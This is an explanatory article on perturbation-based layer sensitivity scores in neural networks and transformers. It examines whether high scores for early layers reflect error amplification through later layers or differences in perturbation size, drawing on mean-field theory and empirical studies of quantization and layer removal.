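# Layer sensitivity scores and depth amplification in neural networks

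## What does a perturbation-based sensitivity score measure?

A layer's sensitivity score is the average change in a neural network's output or loss when an experimenter disturbs only that layer. The scores are used to rank layers. Engineers use them to decide where a model can tolerate lower numerical precision, or which parts need protection against hardware faults. Researchers who study how models work internally use them to look for the layers that a task depends on.

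Because layers run one after another, a disturbance near the input passes through more of the network than one near the output, and it may grow on the way. An early layer can therefore score high without holding anything specific to the task.

### Layers, the residual stream and the Jacobian

A neural network computes its output in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector), combines them using weights set during training, and outputs a new vector. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a vector. These vectors go through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. In many papers, "layer" means a whole block.

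Each block adds its output to the vector it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the blocks so far. The stream does no processing of its own, and anything added to it, including errors, stays there until a later block cancels it, so noise that enters at block 3 can still be part of the sum at block 30.

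Many transformers use a design called pre-norm, in which each block rescales its input to a standard size before using it. Writing $h_l$ for the stream after block $l$ and $F_l$ for the block's own computation,

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + F_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1})).$$

The rescaling applies only to the copy that the block works on, so the stream itself keeps its length. In the older post-norm design, *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) explains, the normalisation comes after the addition and limits the stream's length. In pre-norm models the stream tends to get longer with depth, and Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, observed rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B, a large open language model. However, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that a pre-norm block's computation depends far more on the stream's direction than on its length.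 An error therefore affects later blocks mainly by turning the stream, and an error of fixed length turns a short vector further than a long one.

What a layer does to a small error depends on its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each output number for a small change in each input number. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1^2,\; x_1 + x_2/2)$. At the point (1, 1) its Jacobian is

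$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 changes the output by (0.0201, 0.01), close to the (0.02, 0.01) that the Jacobian predicts. The error grows from length 0.01 to about 0.022. Raising $x_2$ by 0.01 changes the output by (0, 0.005), so the error halves. Whether this layer enlarges or shrinks an error therefore depends on the error's direction. The Jacobian's predictions become less accurate for larger errors.

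### The general formula

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. If a disturbance cuts the probability from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss on that token rises by 0.22.

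To score layer $l$, the experimenter runs the model on a data set and records the result, then runs it again on the same data with layer $l$ disturbed, and averages the difference:

$$S_l = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} d\big(f(x),\, \tilde f_l(x)\big).$$

Here $D$ is the data set, $f$ is the original model, $\tilde f_l$ is the model with the disturbance at layer $l$, and $d$ is a measure of change. If change is measured by the loss, $d$ is the loss with the disturbance minus the loss without it. *SAFER* (Yvinec, Dapogny and Bailly, 2023) defines layer importance in nearly the same way for neural networks in general. It uses the negative of the expected distance between the two models' outputs, so the most important layer has the lowest value.

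"The rest of the model as it was" refers to the weights. The later layers still compute their outputs from the disturbed vector, so $S_l$ depends on them as much as on layer $l$. Some other layer scores don't depend on later layers. For example, *Beyond Outliers* (2026) describes a score that uses the cosine of the angle between a layer's input and its output, which doesn't require a second run.

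A layer's sensitivity score also depends on the state of the rest of the model. In *ScaleBITS*, Li, Chou and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers of a heavily compressed model that would gain most from extra precision. They used derivatives to estimate each layer's effect on the loss, once around the original model and once around the compressed one. The estimates around the original model failed to rank the layers sensibly. Those around the compressed model ranked them correctly but overstated the size of the effects.

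### What to disturb, and how

An experimenter can disturb a layer's weights, the output of a block before it joins the residual stream, or the stream itself. *Mixed Precision Post Training Quantization of Neural Networks with Sensitivity Guided Search* (Schaefer, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adds Gaussian noise to one array of weights at a time and uses the change in loss as the score. Noise in the weights is multiplied by the block's current input before it reaches the stream, so the resulting error differs from token to token. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) adds noise directly to the vectors that leave a layer.

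The choice between perturbing a block's output and perturbing the stream can by itself bias the comparison between layers. If a block's output is a tenth as long as the stream it joins, a 5 per cent disturbance of the output is only a 0.5 per cent disturbance of the stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the length of the blocks' outputs relative to the stream held fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and recovered only in the last few layers. Equal percentage noise on block outputs would therefore disturb the stream by a smaller percentage in most of the second half than in the first.

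Besides adding random noise, Yvinec and colleagues set a random share of the weights or activations (the numbers a layer produces during a run) to zero, which resembles pruning. They also changed a random share of them by large amounts, which resembles memory faults. They hoped to find a criterion that takes little compute and predicts the layer ranking for any disturbance, but no candidate was best across all the architectures and kinds of noise they tried.

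Scaling multiplies a vector by $1 + \delta$. Scaling the whole pre-norm stream leaves the next block's normalised input unchanged. But if only one block's output is scaled, this changes how much that block contributes to the stream, which usually changes the stream's direction and therefore the next block's input.

Removing a block lets the stream pass by unchanged, so the size of the disturbance is the size of whatever the block would have added. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, removed blocks one at a time in six training runs of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Between an early and the final checkpoint, the share of positions at which removing a block changed the model's top prediction rose from 29 to 37 per cent on average. This rise does not show that the rest of the network had become more sensitive,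 because the missing contribution had also grown, from 0.39 to 0.59 of the stream's size. When Tao and colleagues rescaled the disturbances to a common relative size, the response of the output went down slightly.

Quantization rounds numbers to store them in fewer bits, and the size of the resulting error also depends on the layer. Values in a group share one scale, so a few very large values can make the rounding of the others less accurate. *MXSens* (Harma, Chakraborty et al., 2026) quantizes a single linear layer (one weight matrix within a block) and measures the error at the model's final output. A high score may mean that rounding causes a large error in the layer, that the network after that layer responds strongly to the error, or both.

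### How large a disturbance

An absolute disturbance has the same length at every layer. In a pre-norm model, it is proportionally larger at early layers because the residual stream tends to grow with depth. If the stream has length 10 after one block and 200 after a much later one, noise of length 1 is 10 per cent of the first vector's length and 0.5 per cent of the second's.

A relative perturbation avoids this by setting the size of the disturbance as a fraction of the vector it is added to. Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, writes it as

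$$\tilde x = x + \eta\,\mathrm{rms}(x)\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise, $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is the root of the mean squared entry of $x$, and $\eta$ is the noise level. With $\eta = 0.01$ the noise is about 1 per cent of the typical entry, at any depth. "Relative" still has to be relative to something. *The Attribution Blind Spot* uses the standard deviation of the layer's activations, and Schaefer and colleagues use the largest weight in the array, which means that one outlying weight can raise the noise on all the others.

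### What to read off

The loss is the obvious thing to measure because training reduces it, but a disturbance can also lower it by luck. Suppose a model gives each of two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5, and a disturbance shifts the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6. The loss rises by 0.22 if the first token comes next and falls by 0.18 if the second does. The change in loss is therefore informative only when averaged over many tokens.

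The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two sets of probabilities directly, without regard to which token came next:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

Here $p$ is the original probability distribution, $q$ is the disturbed one, and the sum is over the vocabulary. In the example, the KL divergence is 0.02, which is also the average change in loss if the two tokens occur equally often. KL divergence is never negative, and it is positive whenever the probabilities differ from the original model's, even if the change is an improvement.

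A third option is the distance between vectors, either at the output or somewhere inside the network. At the output, the vectors are usually logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit changes this distance but not the probabilities. Tarawneh found that logit distance and KL divergence gave similar trends with depth for small ten-class classifiers, but that only KL divergence was meaningful for language models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens.

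The same intervention can score differently depending on whether its effect is measured on hidden vectors or on the model's output. When Csordás and colleagues skipped blocks in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, the contributions of the blocks that followed changed little, so a ranking based on hidden vectors would have put the skipped blocks near the bottom. But skipping them affected the model's output probabilities as much as skipping other blocks did.

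### An early layer that scores higher

Suppose a language model has 32 blocks, the depth that *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) lists for Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B. An experimenter adds noise equal to 1 per cent of the stream's size after block 3 and measures the average rise in loss, then does the same after block 30. The loss rises by 0.04 with noise after block 3 and by 0.01 with noise after block 30. These figures are invented, but Harma and colleagues report higher scores for early layers in LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B when they quantize one layer at a time.

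Block 3 may contribute more to the task. Much of the later computation could depend on the results of early blocks, so corrupting those results would hurt performance more than corrupting a late adjustment to the prediction.

The gap may also arise because the error from block 3 has more layers in which to grow. It passes through 29 further blocks, while the error from block 30 passes through only two. The downstream gain is the factor by which a disturbance has grown or shrunk when it reaches the output. A gain above one is called amplification, and a gain below one absorption. If the loss rose in proportion to the error, the 27 extra blocks would need to enlarge the error by only a little over 5 per cent each to produce the fourfold gap. On this account, the score would be high even if block 3 output zero for every input. Removing the block would then change nothing, but noise added just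 after it would still travel through the remaining 29 blocks and raise the loss by exactly as much as the same noise added just before it.

Harma and colleagues favour amplification as the explanation for their results. The pattern fits, but larger errors in the early layers would also fit, because quantization does not give every layer an error of the same relative size. In a fourth model, Qwen1.5-7B, the middle layers scored highest, which the number of remaining layers cannot explain by itself. The two explanations can also both be true, since an early block can do important work and have its errors amplified by later layers.

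In *Awakening Dormant Experts* (April 2026), Hu, Zhai and colleagues study mixture-of-experts language models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. They claim that later layers amplify disturbances made in shallow ones, which inflates the shallow layers' scores, and they call this "error cascading". To correct for it, they propose dividing a layer's sensitivity on tokens that the undisturbed model predicts badly by its sensitivity on tokens that the model predicts well.

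## How does a small error grow on its way to the output?

Every layer after a disturbance receives a slightly wrong input and produces a slightly wrong output. For small errors, a layer's output error is approximately its input error multiplied by the layer's Jacobian. The error at the network's output is therefore approximately the original error multiplied by the Jacobians of all the later layers. Error cascading is a claim about how large that product becomes.

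### The product of the later Jacobians

In a plain network, each layer takes in only the output of the layer before it: $x_k = f_k(x_{k-1})$. Suppose an experimenter adds a small error $e_l$ to $x_l$. The next layer then computes

$$f_{l+1}(x_l + e_l) \approx f_{l+1}(x_l) + J_{l+1}\, e_l,$$

so the error after that layer is about $J_{l+1} e_l$. The following layer multiplies this by $J_{l+2}$, and so on up to the last layer, $L$:

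$$e_L \approx J_L\, J_{L-1} \cdots J_{l+2}\, J_{l+1}\, e_l.$$

The downstream gain is the length of $e_L$ divided by the length of $e_l$. Layer $l$'s own Jacobian does not appear in the product, so the layer affects the gain only indirectly, by changing the activations on which the later Jacobians depend.

If every block had the same gain $g$, an error would grow by $g^n$ over $n$ blocks. Small differences in $g$ then matter a great deal:

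| Gain per block | Over 2 blocks | Over 30 blocks | Early error divided by late error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.05 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 1.10 | 1.2 | 17 | 14 |

Two scores can differ by a larger factor than the errors that produce them. For small errors, KL divergence rises with the square of the error, so an error that is 3.9 times as large at the output raises the divergence about 15 times as much, other things being equal. If the fourfold gap between blocks 3 and 30 in the earlier example were a gap in KL divergence, a gain of only 1.026 per block would produce it.

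A layer's gain depends on the error's direction, because the layer stretches some directions and shrinks others. Suppose one layer doubles errors in $x_1$ and halves errors in $x_2$, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every error at its original size, even though multiplying their largest gains would give a gain of four.

### What the nonlinearity does

A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, adds a bias vector $b$, and applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to each entry of the result, $z = Wx + b$. Its Jacobian is

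$$J = \mathrm{diag}(\phi'(z))\, W,$$

which is the weight matrix with each row multiplied by the slope of $\phi$ at that unit's value.

The ReLU function returns $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is either one or zero. A unit that is off passes on none of the error, unless the error is large enough to switch it on. If half the units are off, an error spread evenly over the units loses half its squared length, so its length falls to 71 per cent of its original value.

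The tanh function is S-shaped and flattens at both ends. Its slope is 1 at $z = 0$, 0.42 at $z = 1$ and 0.07 at $z = 2$. A unit with a large value of $z$ is saturated, meaning its output barely changes when its input does, so it shrinks errors.

The weights can undo this shrinking. Near the middle of a sigmoid's range, where the slope is close to its maximum of 0.25, weights that stretch an error well over fourfold make it grow. Saturated units have a much smaller slope, so the weights would have to stretch the error far more. Lagzi (2018), in *Residual networks classify inputs based on their neural transient dynamics*, concludes that a plain network of sigmoid units always suppresses small noise. But the derivation multiplies the noise by the slope and leaves out the weight matrix, so the conclusion does not hold for every set of weights.

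### The threshold in random networks

Networks with random weights are a useful test case because the average gain has a simple formula. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied plain networks whose layers have $N$ units each. They drew the weights from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, and the biases from one with variance $\sigma_b^2$. In a wide network the mean square of the entries of $z$ settles at a fixed value $q^*$, often within four layers. From then on, each layer multiplies the squared length of a small random error by an average of

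$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,\zeta)^2\big],$$

where $\zeta$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The first factor is the stretching by the weights, and the second is the average squared slope of the nonlinearity. For ReLU the average squared slope is one half, so errors keep their size when $\sigma_w^2 = 2$.

Two slightly different inputs become more alike from layer to layer if $\chi_1$ is below one, and move apart if it is above one. Poole and colleagues call these the ordered and chaotic phases. $\chi_1$ is the gain in squared length per layer, so the gain in length is its square root. Over 30 layers, an error shrinks to about a fifth of its original length if $\chi_1 = 0.9$, and grows to about 4.2 times its original length if $\chi_1 = 1.1$.

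Even in the chaotic phase, the growth eventually stops. The correlation between the disturbed and undisturbed vectors falls towards a fixed value, and once it gets there, further layers do not separate them more. Errors therefore grow exponentially only while they are small. A disturbance large enough to scramble the activations after a few layers would have much the same effect on the output whether 20 or 30 layers followed.

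*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same number governs training. Training uses the gradient of the loss, and the gradient at an early layer is the gradient at the output multiplied by the same Jacobians, transposed and in reverse order. The gradient explodes in the chaotic phase. In the ordered phase it vanishes over a depth of about $-1/\ln \chi_1$ layers, which is 9.5 layers for $\chi_1 = 0.9$. Schoenholz and colleagues trained plain networks of many depths on the image data sets MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that training worked only when the network was not much deeper than the distance over which information about the similarity of two inputs survives. A very deep plain network can therefore train only if it starts close to the threshold, where the average gain per layer is close to one.

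These formulas are exact only for infinitely wide layers. In a real network the gain varies from layer to layer, so the average error and the typical error change at different rates. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, gives the example of layers that multiply the squared error by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The mean over many networks stays at its starting value. But one layer of each kind multiplies the squared error by $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$, so the error slowly shrinks in most networks, while a few networks with many factors of 1.1 keep the mean from falling. For tanh networks with 64 units per layer and weights at the infinite-width threshold, Caesar found that the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was only 0.08 of its value at the output. With slightly larger weights, at the threshold corrected for width, it was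 0.83. The result also applies to errors, because Caesar shows that a randomly directed gradient travelling back through such a network grows or shrinks with the same probabilities as a small error travelling forward.

A sensitivity score is also an average over tokens and samples of noise. If the gains vary widely, a few large ones can dominate the score even when most errors shrink. Experimenters can check for this by reporting the median gain as well.

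### Residual connections

In a residual network, $h_k = h_{k-1} + G_k(h_{k-1})$, where $G_k$ stands for everything the block computes, including any normalisation. An error $e$ in the input therefore reaches the output twice, once directly and once through the block. The factor for the block is

$$I + B_k,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and $B_k$ is the Jacobian of $G_k$. For two blocks, the product is

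$$(I + B_2)(I + B_1) = I + B_1 + B_2 + B_2 B_1.$$

The first term carries the error straight to the output. The second and third are each a single block's response to the error, and the last is block 2's response to the change in block 1's output. With 30 blocks, the expansion has $2^{30}$ terms, one for each set of blocks that the error can pass through.

One consequence is that an error doesn't die out simply because the blocks respond weakly to it. If every $B_k$ were zero, the gain would be exactly one. The squared length of the error after one block is

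$$\|e + B_k e\|^2 = \|e\|^2 + 2\, e \cdot B_k e + \|B_k e\|^2,$$

and this is smaller than $\|e\|^2$ only if the middle term is sufficiently negative. So to absorb an error, a block has to respond with a change that points against it. A block with random weights has no tendency to do so: the middle term averages to zero and the last one is positive, so on average the error grows.

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, calculated how fast a small error grows in random residual networks without normalisation. Gradients in these networks typically cannot vanish, which agrees with the formula above, but in most of the designs they considered, growth was slower than exponential. With tanh units, the squared gradient grows roughly as the exponential of the square root of the depth. The residual stream grows in magnitude from block to block, which saturates more units, so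 each block responds less than the one before it. If ReLU units feed a second random weight matrix before the addition, the growth is exponential, because the slope of ReLU does not depend on the size of its input.

The difference is large even at ordinary depths. If every block adds 5 per cent to the error, the error grows by a factor of 4.3 over 30 blocks. If the $k$-th block adds $5/\sqrt{k}$ per cent, the factor is only 1.6. The gain measured in the first few blocks is therefore not enough to predict the gain over the rest of the network.

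### The worst case and the typical case

Many arguments about error growth use an upper bound instead of an average. The norm of a matrix, $\|A\|$, is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. Since no error can grow by more than this at any layer,

$$\frac{\|e_L\|}{\|e_l\|} \le \|J_L\|\, \|J_{L-1}\| \cdots \|J_{l+1}\|.$$

Each additional layer multiplies the bound by another factor. If the norms are above one, as they usually are, the bound grows exponentially with the number of remaining layers. Hu and colleagues use a bound of this type to justify their proposed ratio.

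A random example shows how far this can be from what happens to an ordinary error. Let the stream have $d$ entries, with $d$ large, and let the entries of each $B_k$ be independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance $0.09/d$. Each entry of $B_k e$ then has variance $0.09\,\|e\|^2/d$, and there are $d$ of them, so

$$\|B_k e\|^2 \approx 0.09\,\|e\|^2.$$

The middle term in the formula for the squared length is close to zero, so the error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.09}$, or about 1.044, per block and about 3.6 over 30 blocks.

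The bound depends on the norm of $B_k$. The norm of a large random square matrix with entry variance $s^2/d$ is close to $2s$, which here is 0.6. A block can therefore multiply an error by at most 1.6, and 30 blocks by at most $1.6^{30}$, which is about 1.3 million. Both calculations are correct for the same network. To come near the bound, the error would have to arrive at every block pointing in the direction that block stretches most. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random error has almost no component in any particular direction, and independent random blocks don't line up with one another.

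The bound also doesn't depend on the sign of $B_k$. Suppose every $B_k$ were $-0.6$ times the identity matrix. Its norm would still be 0.6, so adding the norms of $I$ and $B_k$ would still give 1.6 per block and 1.3 million over 30 blocks. But each block would shrink every error to 40 per cent of its length, leaving about a trillionth of it after 30 blocks. An upper bound that grows exponentially therefore cannot show that early errors are amplified, because the errors themselves could grow exponentially, stay the same or disappear.

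The same gap appears in trained networks. In *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023) derived a bound from the norms of the weight matrices and took it to indicate that deeper layers amplify the rounding errors of earlier ones. They then measured the relative gain, the fractional change in the output divided by the fractional change in the input, for two image classifiers on 16,500 images. When they perturbed the images with DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image, the average relative gain was about 102 for AlexNet and 117 for VGG-19. With random perturbations of the same size, it was below 2 for AlexNet and about 3 for VGG-19.

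DeepFool looks for a wrong classification, not the largest gain, so the true worst case may be even higher. The random figures are more relevant to layer scores, because experimenters usually add random noise. Rounding errors are probably closer to the random case too, since nobody chooses their direction to do damage. But both sets of figures are for errors in the input, so they don't show how the gain changes with the layer where an error enters.

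### Exponential growth in the remaining depth

Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017) made an influential statement of the amplification argument in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, claiming that a perturbation at any layer grows exponentially with the number of layers that remain. They based this claim on a theorem about how the length of a curve of inputs, such as a circle, changes as it passes through the layers of a random network. For plain networks with ReLU or hard tanh units (a version of tanh made of straight lines), they proved that the expected length is at least a certain base raised to the power of the depth.

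Unlike the product of norms, this is a lower bound, so it could in principle establish growth, but only if the base is above one. The base depends on the size of the weights, and the theorem fixes it only up to a constant factor. By the formula of Poole and colleagues, a random ReLU network with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ has an average gain of exactly one. Consistent with this, Raghu and colleagues found no exponential growth in their CIFAR-10 network at that setting before training. During training the weights became larger, and the curve then lengthened exponentially with depth, except at the pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values, and at the final layer. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using statistics over a batch of examples, reduced the lengthening.

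To test how error growth affects layer sensitivity, Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to high accuracy and added noise to the weights of one layer at a time. Noise of magnitude 0.25 lowered the accuracy by 0.7 when added to the first layer, but by barely 0.02 when added to the fifth. They found the same pattern for many scales of the initial weights.

This is strong evidence that the early layers were more sensitive to that noise, but weaker evidence that amplification was the reason. If accuracy fell in proportion to the error and amplification were the only cause, each of the four intervening steps would have to multiply the error by about 2.4. The noise had the same absolute magnitude in every layer, so it was proportionally larger where the weights were smaller. The first layer may also have mattered more to the classification, and the test does not separate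 these explanations from amplification.

In a second experiment, Raghu and colleagues froze all but one layer of a random network for recognising handwritten digits and trained only that layer. The network performed better when the trained layer was earlier. Earlier layers apparently had more influence over the output because more layers followed them, and this helped learning. The same influence would make noise in those layers more harmful, so in this respect a layer's usefulness is hard to separate from its downstream gain.

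### Errors that start at different sizes

Early layers can also score high because the experimenter perturbed them more strongly. This happens easily in pre-norm transformers, where the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, so a perturbation of fixed size is relatively larger in early layers.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, analysed this design. Because of the normalisation, an error of a given length changes a block's input half as much if the stream is twice as long. The block's Jacobian $B_k$ shrinks accordingly, and the factor $I + B_k$ approaches the identity. Writing $\sigma_k$ for the standard deviation of the stream's entries at block $k$, Sun and colleagues bound the total gain of the network by

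$$\prod_k \left(1 + \frac{a}{\sigma_k} + \frac{b}{\sigma_k^2}\right),$$

with constants $a$ and $b$. If $\sigma_k$ grows exponentially, the later factors approach one so quickly that the whole product stays below a fixed limit, however many blocks the model has. So although it is an upper bound on a product, it need not grow exponentially with depth.

Sun and colleagues state in their abstract that the variance of the stream grows exponentially with depth, but their lemma only places it between linear and exponential growth. For linear growth, they give a bound on the gain that is also linear in the depth. But inserting $\sigma_k = \sqrt{k}$ into their formula, with $a > 0$, gives a product that grows roughly as $e^{2a\sqrt{L}}$, which is faster than linear and slower than exponential. Yang and Schoenholz found the same form of growth for squared gradients in tanh residual networks. Sun and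 colleagues' analysis also assumes independent Gaussian weights and activations, which trained models do not have.

Sun and colleagues trained a 130-million-parameter LLaMA-style model for 10,000 steps. The variance stayed fairly stable in the early layers, but in the last layer it rose to as much as 175, a standard deviation of about 13. In the trained LLaMA2-7B, the Jacobians of the deeper blocks were close to the identity.

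Noise of the same absolute size can therefore change the output more when it is added early. Suppose an experimenter adds noise of length 1, once where the stream has length 10 and once near the end, where it has length 200. Both errors reach the output through the identity matrices with length 1. But the early error also changes the input of every later block by a noticeable fraction, and the outputs of those blocks make up most of the final stream. If these outputs change in the same proportion as their inputs, the early error grows to 10 per cent of the final stream, 20 times the size of the late one.

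The early error has grown in length from 1 to 20, a gain of 20, but it is still the same fraction of the stream. The fraction is the better measure here because a pre-norm transformer normalises the stream again before computing the logits, so its output depends on the stream's direction, not its length. The downstream gain is 1 by that measure, and the whole difference between the two scores comes from the size of the noise. The twentyfold difference could become several hundredfold when measured in KL divergence.

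Noise set as a fixed fraction of each block's output can cause a similar mismatch, as the measurements on Llama 3.1 70B suggest. Setting the noise as a fraction of the stream removes the mismatch but does not make the gain equal at all depths. An early error of 1 per cent, in a stream of length 10, has length 0.1. If later blocks did not respond to it, it would still have length 0.1 at the end, or 0.05 per cent of a stream of length 200. To be 1 per cent of the final stream, it would have to grow twentyfold. With relative perturbations, the growth of the stream therefore lowers the scores of early layers, and a high early score means that later blocks amplified the error enough to outweigh this effect.

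Sun and colleagues also trained two versions of the 130-million-parameter model from scratch, identical except that one was pre-norm and the other post-norm, and removed one layer at a time. In the pre-norm model, removing most layers after the first made almost no difference to accuracy on a set of science questions. The order was reversed in the post-norm model, where removing early layers did little harm and removing deep ones did more. BERT-Large, an older post-norm model, showed the reversed pattern too. If the number of remaining layers determined the ranking, changing the normalisation should not have reversed it.

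Because these tests removed layers, the size of the disturbance also differed between the two designs. But a third version of the model shows how much scale matters. Sun and colleagues multiplied the normalised input of each pre-norm layer by $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the layer's position. This held the variance in the last layer to about 25. Removing a deep layer then did more harm than before, and the harm from removing a layer was more even across the network.

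## Do trained networks amplify early errors?

Whether a trained network amplifies early errors depends on its architecture, its training and the size of the error. Tarawneh made the widest comparison, covering thirteen architectures trained for the purpose and nine public language models, but most of the tests disturbed all layers at once.

### Total amplification and depth

In these tests, noise enters at every weight matrix and at every activation vector that a weight matrix multiplies. Each of these places is a site, and the noise at every site has the same relative size $\eta$. The total amplification is the relative change in the logits $z$ per unit of noise, as the noise becomes very small:

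$$G = \lim_{\eta \to 0} \frac{1}{\eta} \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde z - z\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|^2}}.$$

If $G = 5$, noise of 0.1 per cent at every site changes the logits by about 0.5 per cent. (The exponents below come from a version of $G$ that uses KL divergence in place of logit distance.) The noise at one site is independent of the noise at another, so the squared effects add up:

$$G^2 = \sum_i q_i,$$

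where $q_i$ is the squared relative change per unit of noise at site $i$ alone. Each $q_i$ is in effect a squared sensitivity score.

Suppose that a relative error has the same effect on the output wherever it enters. Every extra layer then adds the same amount to $G^2$, which gives Tarawneh's growth law:

$$G(D)^2 \approx G_0^2 + \kappa s^2 D.$$

Here $D$ is the number of layers, $G_0^2$ is the contribution of the sites at the two ends of the network, and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the architecture and width. The factor $s$ multiplies each block's output before it joins the residual stream, and is 1 in a plain network. In a deep plain network, $G$ therefore grows as the square root of depth, a depth exponent of 0.5.

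So an exponent of 0.5 can arise without error cascading. $G$ rises because a deeper network has more places for errors to enter. If every layer also enlarged the errors it received by 5 per cent, doubling the depth from 24 to 48 layers would multiply $G$ by about 3.4, compared with 1.4 under the growth law.

| Trained network | Depth exponent of $G$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multilayer perceptron (MLP), width 32 | 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
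| Residual MLP, $s = 1/\sqrt{8}$ | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.36 |
| Residual MLP, $s = 1/\sqrt{D}$ | −0.06 | −0.10 to −0.02 |
| Plain convolutional network | −0.03 | −0.10 to 0.05 |
| Pre-norm vision transformer | −0.06 | −0.07 to −0.05 |
| Post-norm vision transformer | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| GPT-2, 12 to 48 blocks | −0.57 | −0.85 to −0.28 |

The plain MLPs roughly follow the growth law, although the deepest ones lie somewhat above the predicted line. Adding a skip connection alone does not remove the growth. The two residual MLPs differ only in how $s$ depends on depth and are identical at 8 layers, so the block scaling causes the difference between their exponents.

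In the image networks, training affects how $G$ changes with depth as much as design does. Tarawneh predicted in advance that $G$ would grow with depth in a plain convolutional network with post-norm layers, as it does in random plain networks. After training, $G$ instead fell with depth (exponent −0.36), though much of that decline came from the undertrained 64-layer models. In most of the standard image networks, $G$ was flat or fell slightly with depth after training.

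Raghu and colleagues found that training increased the growth of perturbations in a CIFAR-10 network. However, they measured the absolute length of a curve of inputs, and larger weights can increase both that length and the size of the activations. The error then grows in absolute size but stays the same fraction of the activations, which $G$ would not measure as growth.

In GPT-2, $G$ falls from 7.3 in the 12-block model to 3.4 in the 48-block model, even though the larger model has four times as many sites. Each block's average contribution to $G^2$ drops from about 4.4 to 0.24. The noise level that halves the model's accuracy rises from 15 to 30 per cent, so the deeper models also tolerate large disturbances better.

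But the deeper GPT-2 models are also wider, with vectors growing from 768 to 1,600 numbers, so Tarawneh does not attribute the trend to depth alone. Width has a large effect in the plain MLPs, where the amount each layer adds to $G^2$, measured with logit distance, fell from 2.05 at width 32 to 0.03 at width 512.

The Pythia models, another family in the same data, help separate the effects of depth and width. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 blocks, but $G$ is 29.7 in the narrower 410M model and 7.5 in the wider 1.4B model. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B have the same width, and $G$ rises from 5.6 with 16 blocks to 7.5 with 24, an exponent of about 0.75. This is the opposite direction from GPT-2. One pair of models can't establish a trend, but it is a reason not to attribute the GPT-2 figure to adding layers.

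### From the total to the single layer

Even an exact value of $G$ gives little information about whether early layers have higher scores than late ones. For example, $G^2$ is the same whether four successive layers contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 to it or 1, 2, 3 and 4.

Tarawneh's argument about pre-norm networks shows how much sensitivity scores and depth amplification can differ. Each block receives a normalised input, so its output has about the same length at any depth, but the length of the stream grows roughly as $\sqrt{l}$, where $l$ is the block's position. If the noise is a fixed fraction of the block's output, its size relative to the stream is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt{l}$. If relative errors in the stream have the same effect wherever they enter, block $l$ contributes an amount proportional to $1/l$.

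Block 3 would therefore contribute ten times as much as block 30. Yet the total would hardly depend on depth, because going from 8 to 64 blocks raises the sum of $1/l$ from 2.7 to 4.7, which raises $G$ by a third. So the depth exponent can be near zero even when the scores are heavily concentrated in the early blocks. In this example, the concentration comes entirely from the size of the noise relative to the stream, and no relative error grows on its way to the output.

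For plain MLPs, Tarawneh also measured each layer separately, with 1 per cent noise and five training runs at each of four depths from 4 to 24 layers. Every hidden layer had a squared score of about 2 to 3. The first hidden layers of a 24-layer network were about as sensitive as the last ones, even though their errors passed through some twenty more layers to reach the output. This is the most direct evidence against a general rule that early errors grow, but it covers only small networks without residual connections.

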